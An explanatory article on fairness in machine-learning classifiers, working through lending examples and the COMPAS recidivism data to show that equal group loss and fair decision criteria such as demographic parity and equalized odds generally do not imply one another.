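# Does fairness of the loss imply fair decisions by a classifier?

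## What do "fair loss" and "fair decisions" mean?

A classifier is a rule that uses the available facts about a case to guess which class the case belongs to. It might guess whether an email is spam, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a borrower will repay. Machine learning builds such rules from past cases with recorded outcomes. Banks, employers and courts apply them to people, and since about 2016 researchers have written many technical papers on when a classifier treats groups of people, such as men and women, fairly. Most of the definitions they propose count a classifier as fair if a chosen quantity, computed separately for each group, is equal across the groups.

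The quantity compared between groups can be the average loss, where a loss is a numerical penalty for a wrong prediction. It can also be a rate of decisions, such as how often members of a group get a loan or how often the bank wrongly refuses them. Both quantities come from the same model, but whether equality in one brings equality in the other depends on their exact definitions, which a single lending example can illustrate.

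### One applicant

A bank receives loan applications. About each applicant it knows some features: income, debts, past payments. The applicant's true label is 1 if he or she would repay the loan and 0 if not, and nobody knows it on the day. The applicant also belongs to a group, A or B. A model that the bank has trained on old loans turns the features into a score, here an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability of repayment. The bank lends to everyone whose score is above a threshold, say 0.5. That yes or no is the decision. (A real bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to measure fairness. For the definitions, suppose that all the labels are available.)

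Suppose an applicant scores 0.8, so the bank lends to her. There are four common ways to measure how wrong the model was about her.

| Loss | How to compute it | If she repays | If she defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | 0 if the decision matches the label, 1 if it doesn't | 0 | 1 |
| Log loss | minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened | 0.22 | 1.61 |
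| Squared loss (Brier score) | the squared distance between score and label | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Hinge loss | 1 minus the margin, or 0 if that is negative | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The hinge loss is used with support vector machines, a family of classifiers whose raw scores are positive for yes and negative for no, with labels of +1 and −1. A score of 0.8 on the bank's scale becomes 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 on this scale. The margin is the label times the raw score, so it is 0.6 if she repays and −0.6 if she defaults.

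The 0-1 loss depends only on the decision, while the other three depend on the score. In scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, the manual of a widely used programming library, the Brier score and log loss take a model's predicted probabilities as input, and the zero-one loss takes its predicted class. Two applicants who score 0.51 and 0.99 both get loans, and if both repay, the 0-1 loss is zero for both, but the log loss is 0.67 for the first and 0.01 for the second. If the bank raises its threshold to 0.85, the applicant with 0.8 no longer gets a loan. If she would have repaid, her 0-1 loss rises from 0 to 1, and her other three losses don't change.

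### The loss of a group

The average of a loss over the members of one group is the group loss, or group risk. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, already had a formal definition of it. Write ℓ for the loss, Y for the true label and f(X) for what the model outputs on features X. Then the loss of group A is

L(A) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) | group A ],

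where E stands for the average. Equal group loss is the condition that L(A) = L(B), and likewise for every further group.

*Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) gives the clearest statement of this condition as a definition of fairness. It calls a predictor perfectly fair with respect to a loss if all groups have the same average loss. The loss should capture everything that matters about the prediction problem except fairness, so that fairness only requires that performance not vary with group membership. The paper lists work by Donini and others (2018) among the forerunners of this definition. Their condition is nearly the same, but it differs in an important way because it averages the loss only over people whose true label is positive.

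Equal group loss is defined with respect to a chosen loss ℓ, and a model can satisfy it for one loss but not another. Suppose that everyone in both groups repays. The model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.8, while in group B it gives half the people a score of 1 and the other half 0.717. The average squared loss is 0.04 in each group, so the model is fair by that measure, but the average log loss is 0.22 in group A and 0.17 in group B.

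With the 0-1 loss, a group's loss is its error rate, the share of the group that the classifier gets wrong. Equal group loss then means equal error rates. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) proposed this condition in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* as one of several ways a classifier might avoid what they called disparate mistreatment.

### The table of outcomes

Definitions of fair decisions are based on counts of who received each decision. Suppose 100 people in group A apply for a loan, and 60 of them would repay it.

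| Group A | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank lends | 48 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 58 |
| Bank refuses | 12 (false negatives) | 30 (true negatives) | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group whose true label is positive, here 60%. The selection rate is the share that receives the positive decision, 58%. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that get a loan, 48 out of 60 or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default that get one, 10 out of 40 or 25%. The error rate is 22%, from 12 refusals of people who would repay and 10 loans to people who would default.

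Group B also has 100 applicants, but only 40 would repay. Each notion of fairness sets a different requirement for how the bank treats group B, given how it treated group A.

| Criterion | Condition | What group B must look like |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | equal selection rates | 58 loans |
| Equal opportunity | equal true positive rates | loans for 32 of the 40 who would repay |
| Equalized odds | equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates | loans for 32 of the 40 who would repay and for 15 of the 60 who would default |
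| Calibration within groups | in each group, the share of repayers at a given score equals that score | of the people who score 0.7, 70% would repay |
| Equal group loss (0-1 loss) | equal error rates | 22 wrong decisions, of either kind |

Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, list demographic parity, equal false positive and false negative rates (equalized odds), and calibration as arguably the most popular criteria. Demographic parity has the simplest rationale, which is that the two groups should get loans equally often, whatever the labels are. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, considered it badly flawed. A bank could choose 58 borrowers from group A carefully and 58 from group B at random, and still satisfy demographic parity. Worse, a bank that predicted repayment perfectly would violate it, because it would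 lend to 60 people in group A and 40 in group B.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity instead. Both compare people with the same outcome between groups, such as repayers with repayers, and both always permit a perfect predictor. Equal opportunity is weaker because it places conditions only on how the classifier treats people who would repay their loans.

Calibration within groups is a property of the scores and doesn't depend on a threshold. It is appealing because a score of 0.7 means the same thing for a member of either group, so a loan officer has no reason to read it differently. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered it alongside two other conditions: the average score should be the same in both groups among people whose true label is positive, and also among people whose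 true label is negative. These two conditions generalize the equal rates required by equalized odds from decisions to scores. Kleinberg et al. proved that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

"Fair decisions" can therefore mean different things. In the example, equalized odds leads to 47 loans in group B and demographic parity leads to 58, so the bank can't satisfy both. Anyone who claims that equal loss yields fair decisions has to specify which criterion they mean.

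### A warning about names

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Readers will find this inconsistency in the sources, though some of it is harmless. For example, demographic parity is also called statistical parity, as in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026).

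Other terms are confusing because they name both a condition on the loss and a condition on decisions. For Williamson and Menon, a lack of disparate mistreatment means equal overall error rates. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, give disparate mistreatment as another name for equalized odds. Zafar and colleagues, who coined the term, apply it to five different rates, which allows both readings. Anyone who treats the two usages as the same unknowingly assumes that equal loss and fair decisions coincide.

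"Error rate parity" carries the same risk. In *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, it means that groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, which is different from having equal overall error rates. In the lending example, equalized odds meets this condition, but leads to 23 wrong decisions in group B (8 wrongful refusals and 15 bad loans) and 22 in group A. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also point out that in loan default prediction the "positive" class is often default, the undesirable outcome. False positives and false negatives then swap meanings. In the example above, positive means repayment, and a positive decision is a loan.

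### Why researchers turned to group loss

The reasons for defining fairness through a loss, even when the concern is who gets loans, are largely practical. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. This works well when the loss is smooth, and best when it is convex, which means roughly that its graph is a single bowl, so training can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. Decisions are neither smooth nor convex in the parameters. A small adjustment to the model moves every score slightly but usually changes no decisions, until some applicant's score crosses the threshold and the number of approvals jumps.

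Zafar and colleagues wanted to train a classifier under the constraint that the misclassification rates of two groups differ by at most a small amount ε. This constraint is generally not convex, and the resulting problem looked hard to solve. In training, they therefore replaced the difference in rates with a smooth, more tractable proxy, the covariance between group membership and the distance by which misclassified people fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

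Williamson and Menon's approach avoids part of this trouble. If the loss is convex, as the log, squared and hinge losses are for standard linear models, then each group loss is convex, and suitable ways of combining the group losses keep the whole objective convex. These combinations never go down when a group's loss goes up. The average over the worst-off groups is one example. A penalty on the plain gap between two group losses may not keep the objective convex, because subtracting one convex function from another can produce a function that isn't convex. The objective that is convenient to minimize is therefore close to equal group loss, but not identical to it.

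The other advantage of group losses is that they work with many groups. A bank that compares selection rates pair by pair must make one comparison for two groups and 1,225 for fifty, and it cannot list the pairs if the sensitive attribute is continuous, such as income. Williamson and Menon treat the group losses as values of a random variable and measure its spread, which works for two groups, fifty, or a continuum. The mathematics for this already existed in finance, where a risk measure summarizes the possible losses on an investment. The approach is still being developed, and *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) applies the same kind of risk measure to problems with more than two classes and more than two groups.

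This doesn't show that fairness consists in equal group loss. But the practical case for equal group loss would hold if it reliably led to fair decisions, and researchers seem to hope it does. To test their method, Williamson and Menon trained on group losses, then measured the fairness of the result by how far it violated equal opportunity.

### The question, and the short answer

For a given loss and decision criterion, the question is whether equal group loss guarantees that the criterion is met, for every population and every classifier. The converse question is whether meeting the criterion guarantees equal group loss. A single counterexample is enough to disprove either guarantee, while establishing one requires a proof, possibly under extra assumptions.

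In general, equal loss across groups does not guarantee demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds for the usual losses, and none of the three guarantees equal loss. There are exceptions, some of them nearly trivial. For example, the 2018 variant averages the 0-1 loss only over people who would repay. This average is the share of repayers whom the bank refuses, so requiring it to be equal across groups is the same as requiring equal opportunity.

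A classifier can have a nearly fair loss and still treat groups differently in its decisions. Verma and Rubin trained a logistic regression on the German Credit data, the records of 1,000 loan applicants, and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. The model classified 68% of the men and 71% of the women correctly, a difference they judged minor, so it was close to fair by the 0-1 loss. Its true positive rate was 86% for both sexes, so it also met equal opportunity. But it gave a good credit rating to 81% of the men and 75% of the women, and among applicants with bad credit, it gave a good rating to 70% of the men and 55% of the women.

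The error rates here are only nearly equal, so the case is not a strict counterexample, but it does show how groups can have similar error rates even when the classifier treats some of their members very differently. By the published rates, people with bad credit make up only about a third of each group, so mistakes about them carry about a third of the weight in the error rate. A 15-point gap in how the classifier treats them leaves a 3-point gap in the total error rate.

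Training can even improve one kind of fairness while worsening the other. *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (2025) reports an experiment on the Adult data, a standard benchmark drawn from US census records. As the method's main setting increased, the accuracy gap between the groups tended to shrink while the violation of demographic parity grew.

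## If two groups have the same error rate, are they treated the same?

Two groups with the same error rate can be treated differently, because the rate combines two kinds of mistake and the mix can vary greatly between groups. A bank makes one kind when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and the other when it lends to someone who defaults. Both count equally toward the error rate, but the first applicant is denied a loan and the second receives one.

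Take everything as a share of the whole group. Let p be the base rate, q the selection rate and e the error rate, and let TP, FP and FN be the shares of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Everyone who would repay either gets a loan or doesn't, so p = TP + FN. Everyone who gets a loan either would repay it or wouldn't, so q = TP + FP. Subtracting one from the other removes TP:

q − p = FP − FN.

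The error rate is the sum of the same two shares:

e = FP + FN.

Solving the pair gives

FP = (e + q − p) / 2 and FN = (e − q + p) / 2.

In the lending example of the previous section, group A had p = 60%, q = 58% and e = 22%. The formulas return 10% for the bad loans and 12% for the wrongful refusals, as in the table there. (FP and FN are shares of the whole group. Dividing FP by 1 − p gives the false positive rate, and dividing FN by p gives the false negative rate, which is 1 minus the true positive rate.)

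Suppose a bank publishes p and e for a group but not q. Since neither FP nor FN can be negative, |q − p| ≤ e, and in general no tighter bound follows. With a base rate of 50% and an error rate of 10%, the selection rate could be anything from 40%, if all the mistakes are refusals, to 60%, if all of them are loans.

One more number would settle the matter, because p, q and e together determine the whole table of outcomes. So if two groups have the same base rate and the same error rate, then demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds either all hold or all fail. And for any two groups A and B with the same error rate,

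q(A) − q(B) = [p(A) − p(B)] + 2 × [FP(A) − FP(B)].

A classifier can select two groups at different rates even when their error rates are equal, either because their base rates differ or because false positives make up more of the errors in one group than in the other.

### Same number of mistakes, opposite kinds

Suppose each group has 100 loan applicants, 50 of whom would repay. The bank knows only whether each applicant has a credit history, and it lends to everyone who has one. In group A, 40 of the 50 applicants who would repay have a credit history, and none of those who would default do. In group B, all 50 who would repay have one, but so do 10 of those who would default.

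| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people who would repay | 40 | 50 |
| Loans to people who would default | 0 | 10 |
| Refusals of people who would repay | 10 | 0 |
| Refusals of people who would default | 50 | 40 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 20% |

The 0-1 loss is the same in both groups, but all three decision criteria fail. The 20-point gap in selection rates is the largest possible for groups with equal base rates and a 10% error rate. One in five good borrowers in group A is refused a loan, while all good borrowers in group B get one, as do some bad borrowers.

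The bank's rule applies the same standard to everyone, regardless of group. No other rule that uses only credit history would make fewer mistakes in either group, because even in group B, five out of six people with a credit history repay, and even in group A, five out of six people without one default. But having a credit history is a less reliable sign of repayment in B than in A, and lacking one is a less reliable sign of default in A than in B.

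Switching to another loss doesn't help here either. A model trained on both groups together would score people with a credit history at 0.9 and people without one at 0.1, since those are the repayment rates in the combined data. In each group, the score is 0.1 away from the true label for 90 people and 0.9 away for 10, so the log, squared and hinge losses are also equal across the groups.

The differences can be much more extreme when positives are rare. Suppose 5% of each group has a disease, and a positive decision means a referral for treatment. In group A the test refers nobody, so it is wrong about 5% of the group. In group B it refers every patient, plus an equal number of healthy people, so it is wrong about 5% there too. The true positive rate is zero in one group and 100% in the other. A 5% error rate sounds small, but when only 5% of people are ill it leaves room for the test to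 miss all of them. (How small a loss has to be before it guarantees anything about decisions is the subject of a later section.)

### No mistakes at all

In the credit-history example, the base rates were equal, and the whole difference came from the kinds of mistake. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes, so any difference in its selection rates comes from the base rates. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, it selects 60% of A and 30% of B. It violates demographic parity by 30 points, although it satisfies equalized odds and has an error rate of zero in both groups. Hardt and colleagues used this case as an objection to demographic parity.

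For someone who cares about demographic parity, the same case is a reason not to rely on the loss. No classifier has a smaller 0-1 loss than the one in this case, so better prediction won't produce parity.

A bank in this position could equalize both error rates and selection rates, but only by making mistakes on purpose. If each group has 100 applicants, it could refuse 15 good borrowers in group A and lend to 15 bad ones in group B. Both groups would have a selection rate of 45% and an error rate of 15%. But the true positive rate would be 75% in group A and 100% in group B, and all the bad loans would go to group B. An auditor who checked only selection rates and error rates would find no difference between the groups.

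### The COMPAS score

The best-known real case involves COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool developed by Northpointe, now called equivant. It scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using their records and their answers to a long questionnaire. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes the newsroom's test of the tool. ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. It kept only the pretrial scores, matched them to later court and jail records, and included 7,214 people in its comparison of errors.

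Recidivism here means a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets, some municipal offences and arrests for missing a court date. ProPublica counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. A positive prediction is therefore unfavourable to the defendant, and a false positive is someone who scored 5 or more but had no new arrest. The percentages below are calculated from ProPublica's published counts.

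| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate (flagged) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Error rate | 36.2% | 33.0% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The error rates for Black and white defendants differ by about 3 points, but the false positive rates differ by 21 and the false negative rates by 20. False positives made up 60% of the mistakes about Black defendants and 43% of those about white defendants. ProPublica wrote that the algorithm made mistakes "in very different ways" for the two groups.

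The error rates differ by 3 points, which is probably more than chance with samples this large. Whether the gap matters depends on the tolerance. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) suggest in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners may accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 points, depending on the use. With a tolerance of 5 points, COMPAS passes a test of equal error rates, but it fails a test of equal false positive rates even at 10 points.

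A flag is also separate from a decision about someone's liberty. ProPublica's figures compare labels, based on scores from before trial, with later arrests, and they don't include what judges did with the scores. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025), an article on regulation, infers from these figures that more white recidivists received lighter sentences or parole, but the figures don't support that.

"Accuracy" can mean different things in the COMPAS dispute, and the comparison between groups depends on the measure. ProPublica wrote that COMPAS "correctly predicted recidivism" for 59% of white and 63% of Black defendants, but these figures are the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend (the last row of the table). It also reported a "predictive accuracy" of 62.5% for white and 62.3% for Black defendants. That is a concordance score, which measures how often the tool ranks two people in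 the right order. The share of all predictions that were right, which is the sense of accuracy that matches the 0-1 loss, was 67.0% for white and 63.8% for Black defendants.

ProPublica's tables for a separate COMPAS score, which predicts violent reoffending, are less often discussed. With the same cut-off, this score had unequal error rates (38% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants) and unequal false positive rates (38% and 18%). But the error rate is an odd way to judge this score, because violent reoffending was so rare that a rule that flagged nobody would have been wrong about only 14% of Black defendants and 9% of white defendants.

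### The company's reply

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. Its case, as summarized in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, was that ProPublica had used statistics that ignore the two groups' different base rates, and that with the correct statistics both the general and the violent score are "equally accurate for blacks and whites". For the violent score, "equally accurate" can't mean equal error rates, at least at ProPublica's cut-off. The company's main standard was predictive parity, which means that flagged people reoffend equally often in each group. The general score comes close to this standard, since 63% of flagged people reoffended in one group and 59% in the other.

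The argument about base rates is a serious one. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), put it as a matter of mathematics: once a tool has predictive parity, different base rates necessarily produce different false positive rates, false negative rates or both. The reason is a formula due to Alexandra Chouldechova, which Bell and colleagues reproduce. Writing PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate,

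FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The first factor, the odds of reoffending, was 1.63 times as high. So if flags had been equally reliable in both groups, and COMPAS had caught the same share of recidivists in both, the false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. But COMPAS caught 72% of Black recidivists and only 52% of white ones, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38. Flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which multiplies it by 0.85.

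So Northpointe was right that different base rates alone would produce a gap in false positive rates. But predictive parity fixes only the ratio between a group's false positive rate and its true positive rate, not how high either rate is, so it doesn't explain why the tool flagged a much larger share of the recidivists in one group.

The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests, not crimes. Dressel and Farid, who published a study of COMPAS in 2018, noted that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences, which complicates any comparison of false positive rates by race. If some of the recorded "reoffending" reflects where police make arrests, the error rates contain the same distortion.

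Lecture notes on fairness from the University of Toronto describe a toy version of COMPAS that sorts people into a low-risk class, where 10% reoffend, and a high-risk class, where 80% do, and flags everyone in the high-risk class. The high-risk class contains 60% of group A and 50% of group B. The error rates are similar, at 16% for group A and 15% for group B, and 80% of flagged people reoffend in either group, but the false positive rate is 25% in group A and 18% in group B.

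The error rates become exactly equal if 20% of the low-risk class reoffends instead of 10%. The tool is then wrong about one person in five in either class, so its error rate is 20% in any group, however many of its members are high-risk. Yet group A has a false positive rate of 27% and a false negative rate of 14%, while both rates are 20% in group B. A larger share of high-risk members in one group is enough to produce the COMPAS pattern, even though the tool uses one threshold for everyone and its risk estimates are correct in both groups.

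Dressel and Farid also compared COMPAS with untrained people. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), they recruited 400 participants online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. On average, the participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid argued that laypeople were about as accurate and as fair as the tool. Holsinger and colleagues objected that the participants saw only relevant facts and learned after every answer whether they had been right, which courts can't offer a judge. Either way, an overall accuracy between 60% and 70% is compatible with many different distributions of mistakes, whether people or software make the predictions.

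The comparison between men and women gave the opposite result. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Downey (2025) plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and got nearly the same curve for both sexes. But the same score meant different things for men and women. In ProPublica's data, 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of the women. To make a high-risk rating equally reliable for both sexes, Downey had to set the threshold at 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. At those thresholds, the false positive rate was 39% for men and 9% for women, and the tool missed 31% of the men who reoffended and 74% of the women who did.

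### A flaw in the data

ProPublica meant to include only people whose records it could follow for two years, which required a COMPAS screening by April 1, 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied this cut-off to people who didn't reoffend but not to people who did. The data therefore contained 998 too many recidivists, about 40% more than they should have. Removing them lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It doesn't change the false positive rates, which depend only on people who didn't reoffend, so the central finding about false positives still holds. Barenstein found that the false negative rate and the overall accuracy hardly changed either.

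The near-equality of the error rates may not. A group's error rate is an average of its two kinds of error, weighted by the base rate:

e = p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR,

which Bell and colleagues state in terms of accuracy. For Black defendants the false positive rate is the higher of the two, so a lower base rate gives it more weight and raises the error rate. For white defendants the false negative rate is higher, so a lower base rate reduces the error rate. In the overall figure these changes largely cancel out, which is why accuracy as a whole looks stable.

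If the correction removes the same proportion of recidivists from each group, about 31%, and leaves the false negative rates unchanged, the error rates would be roughly 38% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants. The gap would grow from 3 points to nearly 7 and exceed the 5-point tolerance that the published figures meet. COMPAS is therefore a weaker example of equal error rates than it is reputed to be, although the gap in false positive rates is still about three times the gap in error rates.

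## Do fair decisions imply equal losses?

Decisions can be fair while the losses are unequal. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and a bank lends to half of each group. In group A it picks exactly the people who would repay, and in group B it picks at random. The selection rate is 50% in both groups, so demographic parity holds, but the error rate is 0% in group A and 50% on average in group B. If the bank instead picked exactly the people in group B who would not repay, its error rate there would be 100%, and demographic parity would still hold.

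Hardt and colleagues pointed out that a bank can unintentionally choose well in one group and badly in the other if its training data contain few or no members of the second group. The model then has little information about who repays in that group, and equal selection rates don't show this problem.

Equal opportunity can also hold when the losses are unequal. Suppose again that half of each group would repay, and that the bank lends to 90% of the repayers in both groups. If it lends to none of the defaulters in group A and half of them in group B, the error rate is 5% in group A and 30% in group B.

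### Equalized odds

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which is enough to make the error rates equal when the base rates are equal. A group with base rate p has an error rate of p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR, so two groups with the same p, FNR and FPR have the same error rate. If the base rates differ, the weights on the two kinds of mistake differ between the groups. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and the bank lends to 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both.

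| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Refusals of people who would repay | 5 | 2 |
| Loans to people who would default | 10 | 16 |
| Error rate | 15% | 18% |

Repayers have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and defaulters in the two groups also have the same chance as each other. But the bank's error rate is twice as high for defaulters as for repayers, and a larger share of group B defaults, so the bank is wrong more often about group B.

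Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's gives

e(A) − e(B) = [p(A) − p(B)] × (FNR − FPR).

The product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so when base rates differ, equalized odds gives equal error rates only if the false negative rate equals the false positive rate. In the example, the gap is 0.3 × (0.1 − 0.2), or −3 percentage points. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) derives the same identity. Since the false negative and false positive rates lie between 0 and 1, the identity also implies that the error gap can't exceed the base-rate gap. A bank that lends to everyone satisfies equalized odds and reaches this limit, with an error rate of 50% in group A and 80% in group B.

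Hardt and colleagues wrote that equalized odds "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics". This is true of accuracy among repayers and accuracy among defaulters, measured separately. It is also true of the balanced error rate, which adds FNR and FPR without weighting them by the base rate, but not of the ordinary error rate, which does weight them.

Losses that depend on the score can differ between groups even when every decision is correct. Suppose the base rates are equal, and the model scores repayers at 0.99 and defaulters at 0.01 in group A, but at 0.6 and 0.4 in group B. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank makes no mistakes in either group and satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but the average log loss is 0.01 in group A and 0.51 in group B.

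Hardt and colleagues also defined a stricter version of equalized odds for scores, which requires the score distribution to be the same in both groups among repayers and among defaulters. For any loss function, the average loss among repayers, L₁, is then the same in both groups, and so is the average loss among defaulters, L₀. The gap between the group losses is [p(A) − p(B)] × (L₁ − L₀), so even this version gives equal losses only if the base rates p(A) and p(B) are equal or L₁ = L₀.

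Zhao and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in the Adult census data, where the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. In their version of the data, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn that much. They trained neural networks with several fairness methods. Two of these brought the groups close to equalized odds but left an error gap of about 12 points, roughly the same as with no fairness method. Their own method, CFAIR, also came close to equalized odds, and at its strongest setting it almost closed the error gap.

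Unlike the other two, CFAIR trains the classifier on the balanced error rate. Only a quarter of the people in the Adult data are high earners, so a model that minimizes the ordinary error rate tends to miss high earners more often than it wrongly flags low earners. The balanced error rate weights a mistake about a high earner roughly three times as heavily as one about a low earner, which brings FNR and FPR closer together but raised the overall error rate on this data. On the COMPAS data, where 47% of defendants reoffended and the two weights are nearly equal, CFAIR lost less accuracy than the other fairness methods.

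### What demographic parity costs

When base rates differ, demographic parity also rules out small losses in both groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that the two error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap. The proof needs only the fact that a group's selection rate q can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate. Under demographic parity both groups have the same q, so

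|p(A) − p(B)| ≤ |p(A) − q| + |q − p(B)| ≤ e(A) + e(B).

At least one group therefore has an error rate of half the base-rate gap or more. If the selection rates differ by d instead of being equal, the bound drops by d.

The bound applies to the sum of the errors, and the errors can be divided between the groups in many ways. Suppose the earlier bank, which predicts repayment perfectly, has to lend equally often to group A, with a base rate of 60%, and group B, with a base rate of 30%.

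| Selection rate in both groups | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Overall error rate if 90% of applicants are in group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 27% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 3% |

The two error rates add up to 30 points in every row, which is the minimum, but they are equal only when the bank lends to 45% of each group. A bank that wants as few mistakes as possible would lend to 60% of each group, because group A is much larger. All of its mistakes would then be in the smaller group. Zhao and Gordon noted that their bound does not depend on the sizes of the groups, and that the overall error rate can be small even if the minority's is large. In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) showed that the bound has no general formula for more than two groups, but that a linear program can compute it.

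In an experiment on the Adult data in their 2019 paper, Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict income while training a second network to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal features. The training penalized the first network when the second predicted sex accurately. The error rates for men and women below are calculated from the published sums and differences.

| | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strongest penalty |
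|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 18.9 points | 3.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Error rate, men | 19.5% | 20.1% | 23.6% |
| Error rate, women | 8.0% | 9.5% | 12.4% |
| Gap in error rates | 11.5 points | 10.6 points | 11.2 points |

The strongest penalty removed 85% of the gap in selection rates but almost none of the gap in error rates. Error rates rose for both sexes. They sum to 36 points, while demographic parity requires a sum of at least about 17, so most of these errors come from the limits of the model and the data.

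Zhao and Gordon also proved that the gap in error rates is at most the sum of three quantities: how unpredictable the labels are within the groups, how much the groups' features differ, and how much the best rule for one group disagrees with the best rule for the other. If all three are small, the losses are nearly equal. But the theorem holds for every classifier, including one that refuses everyone, whose error rate in each group is that group's base rate. The three quantities must therefore add up to at least the base-rate gap, so the theorem guarantees nearly equal losses only when the groups' base rates are already close.

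### A lower bound under equalized odds

Equalized odds doesn't force errors on its own, since a perfect classifier satisfies it. It does so when the bank also wants the selection rates to be close. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where TPR is the true positive rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap in selection rates is

d = |p(A) − p(B)| × |TPR − FPR|.

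A perfect classifier has TPR − FPR = 1, so its selection gap equals the base-rate gap. To shrink the selection gap, the bank has to bring TPR and FPR closer together, which means telling repayers and defaulters apart less well. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, a paper mainly about finite checklists of fairness criteria, turned this into a lower bound. With p now the base rate of the two groups combined, the overall error rate is at least

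min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − d / |p(A) − p(B)|).

To prove it, we write the overall error rate as p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR, which is at least min(p, 1 − p) × (FNR + FPR). Since FNR + FPR = 1 − (TPR − FPR), this sum is at least 1 − d / |p(A) − p(B)|.

In the example with error rates of 15% and 18%, the selection rates are 55% and 34%, so d is 21 points. The base-rate gap is 30 points. If the groups are the same size, p is 35%, the bound is 0.35 × 0.3, or 10.5%, and the actual error rate is 16.5%. The bound is exact if p is at most one half and the bank makes no bad loans, or if p is at least one half and the bank refuses no good borrowers.

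If the selection rates have to be equal, d is zero and the bound becomes 35%, which the bank could match by refusing everyone. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* uses a different argument to reach the same conclusion, that when base rates differ, only a random classifier satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds.

An invented mortgage example in that paper shows that even this doesn't equalize the losses. In the example, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers repay, and 200 of 2,000 young workers do. The classifier selects 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups, so demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all hold. By the published counts, it misclassifies 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The rates differ because the classifier misclassifies 70% of repayers but only 30% of defaulters, and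 repayers make up a larger share of the experienced group.

### Can both kinds of fairness hold together?

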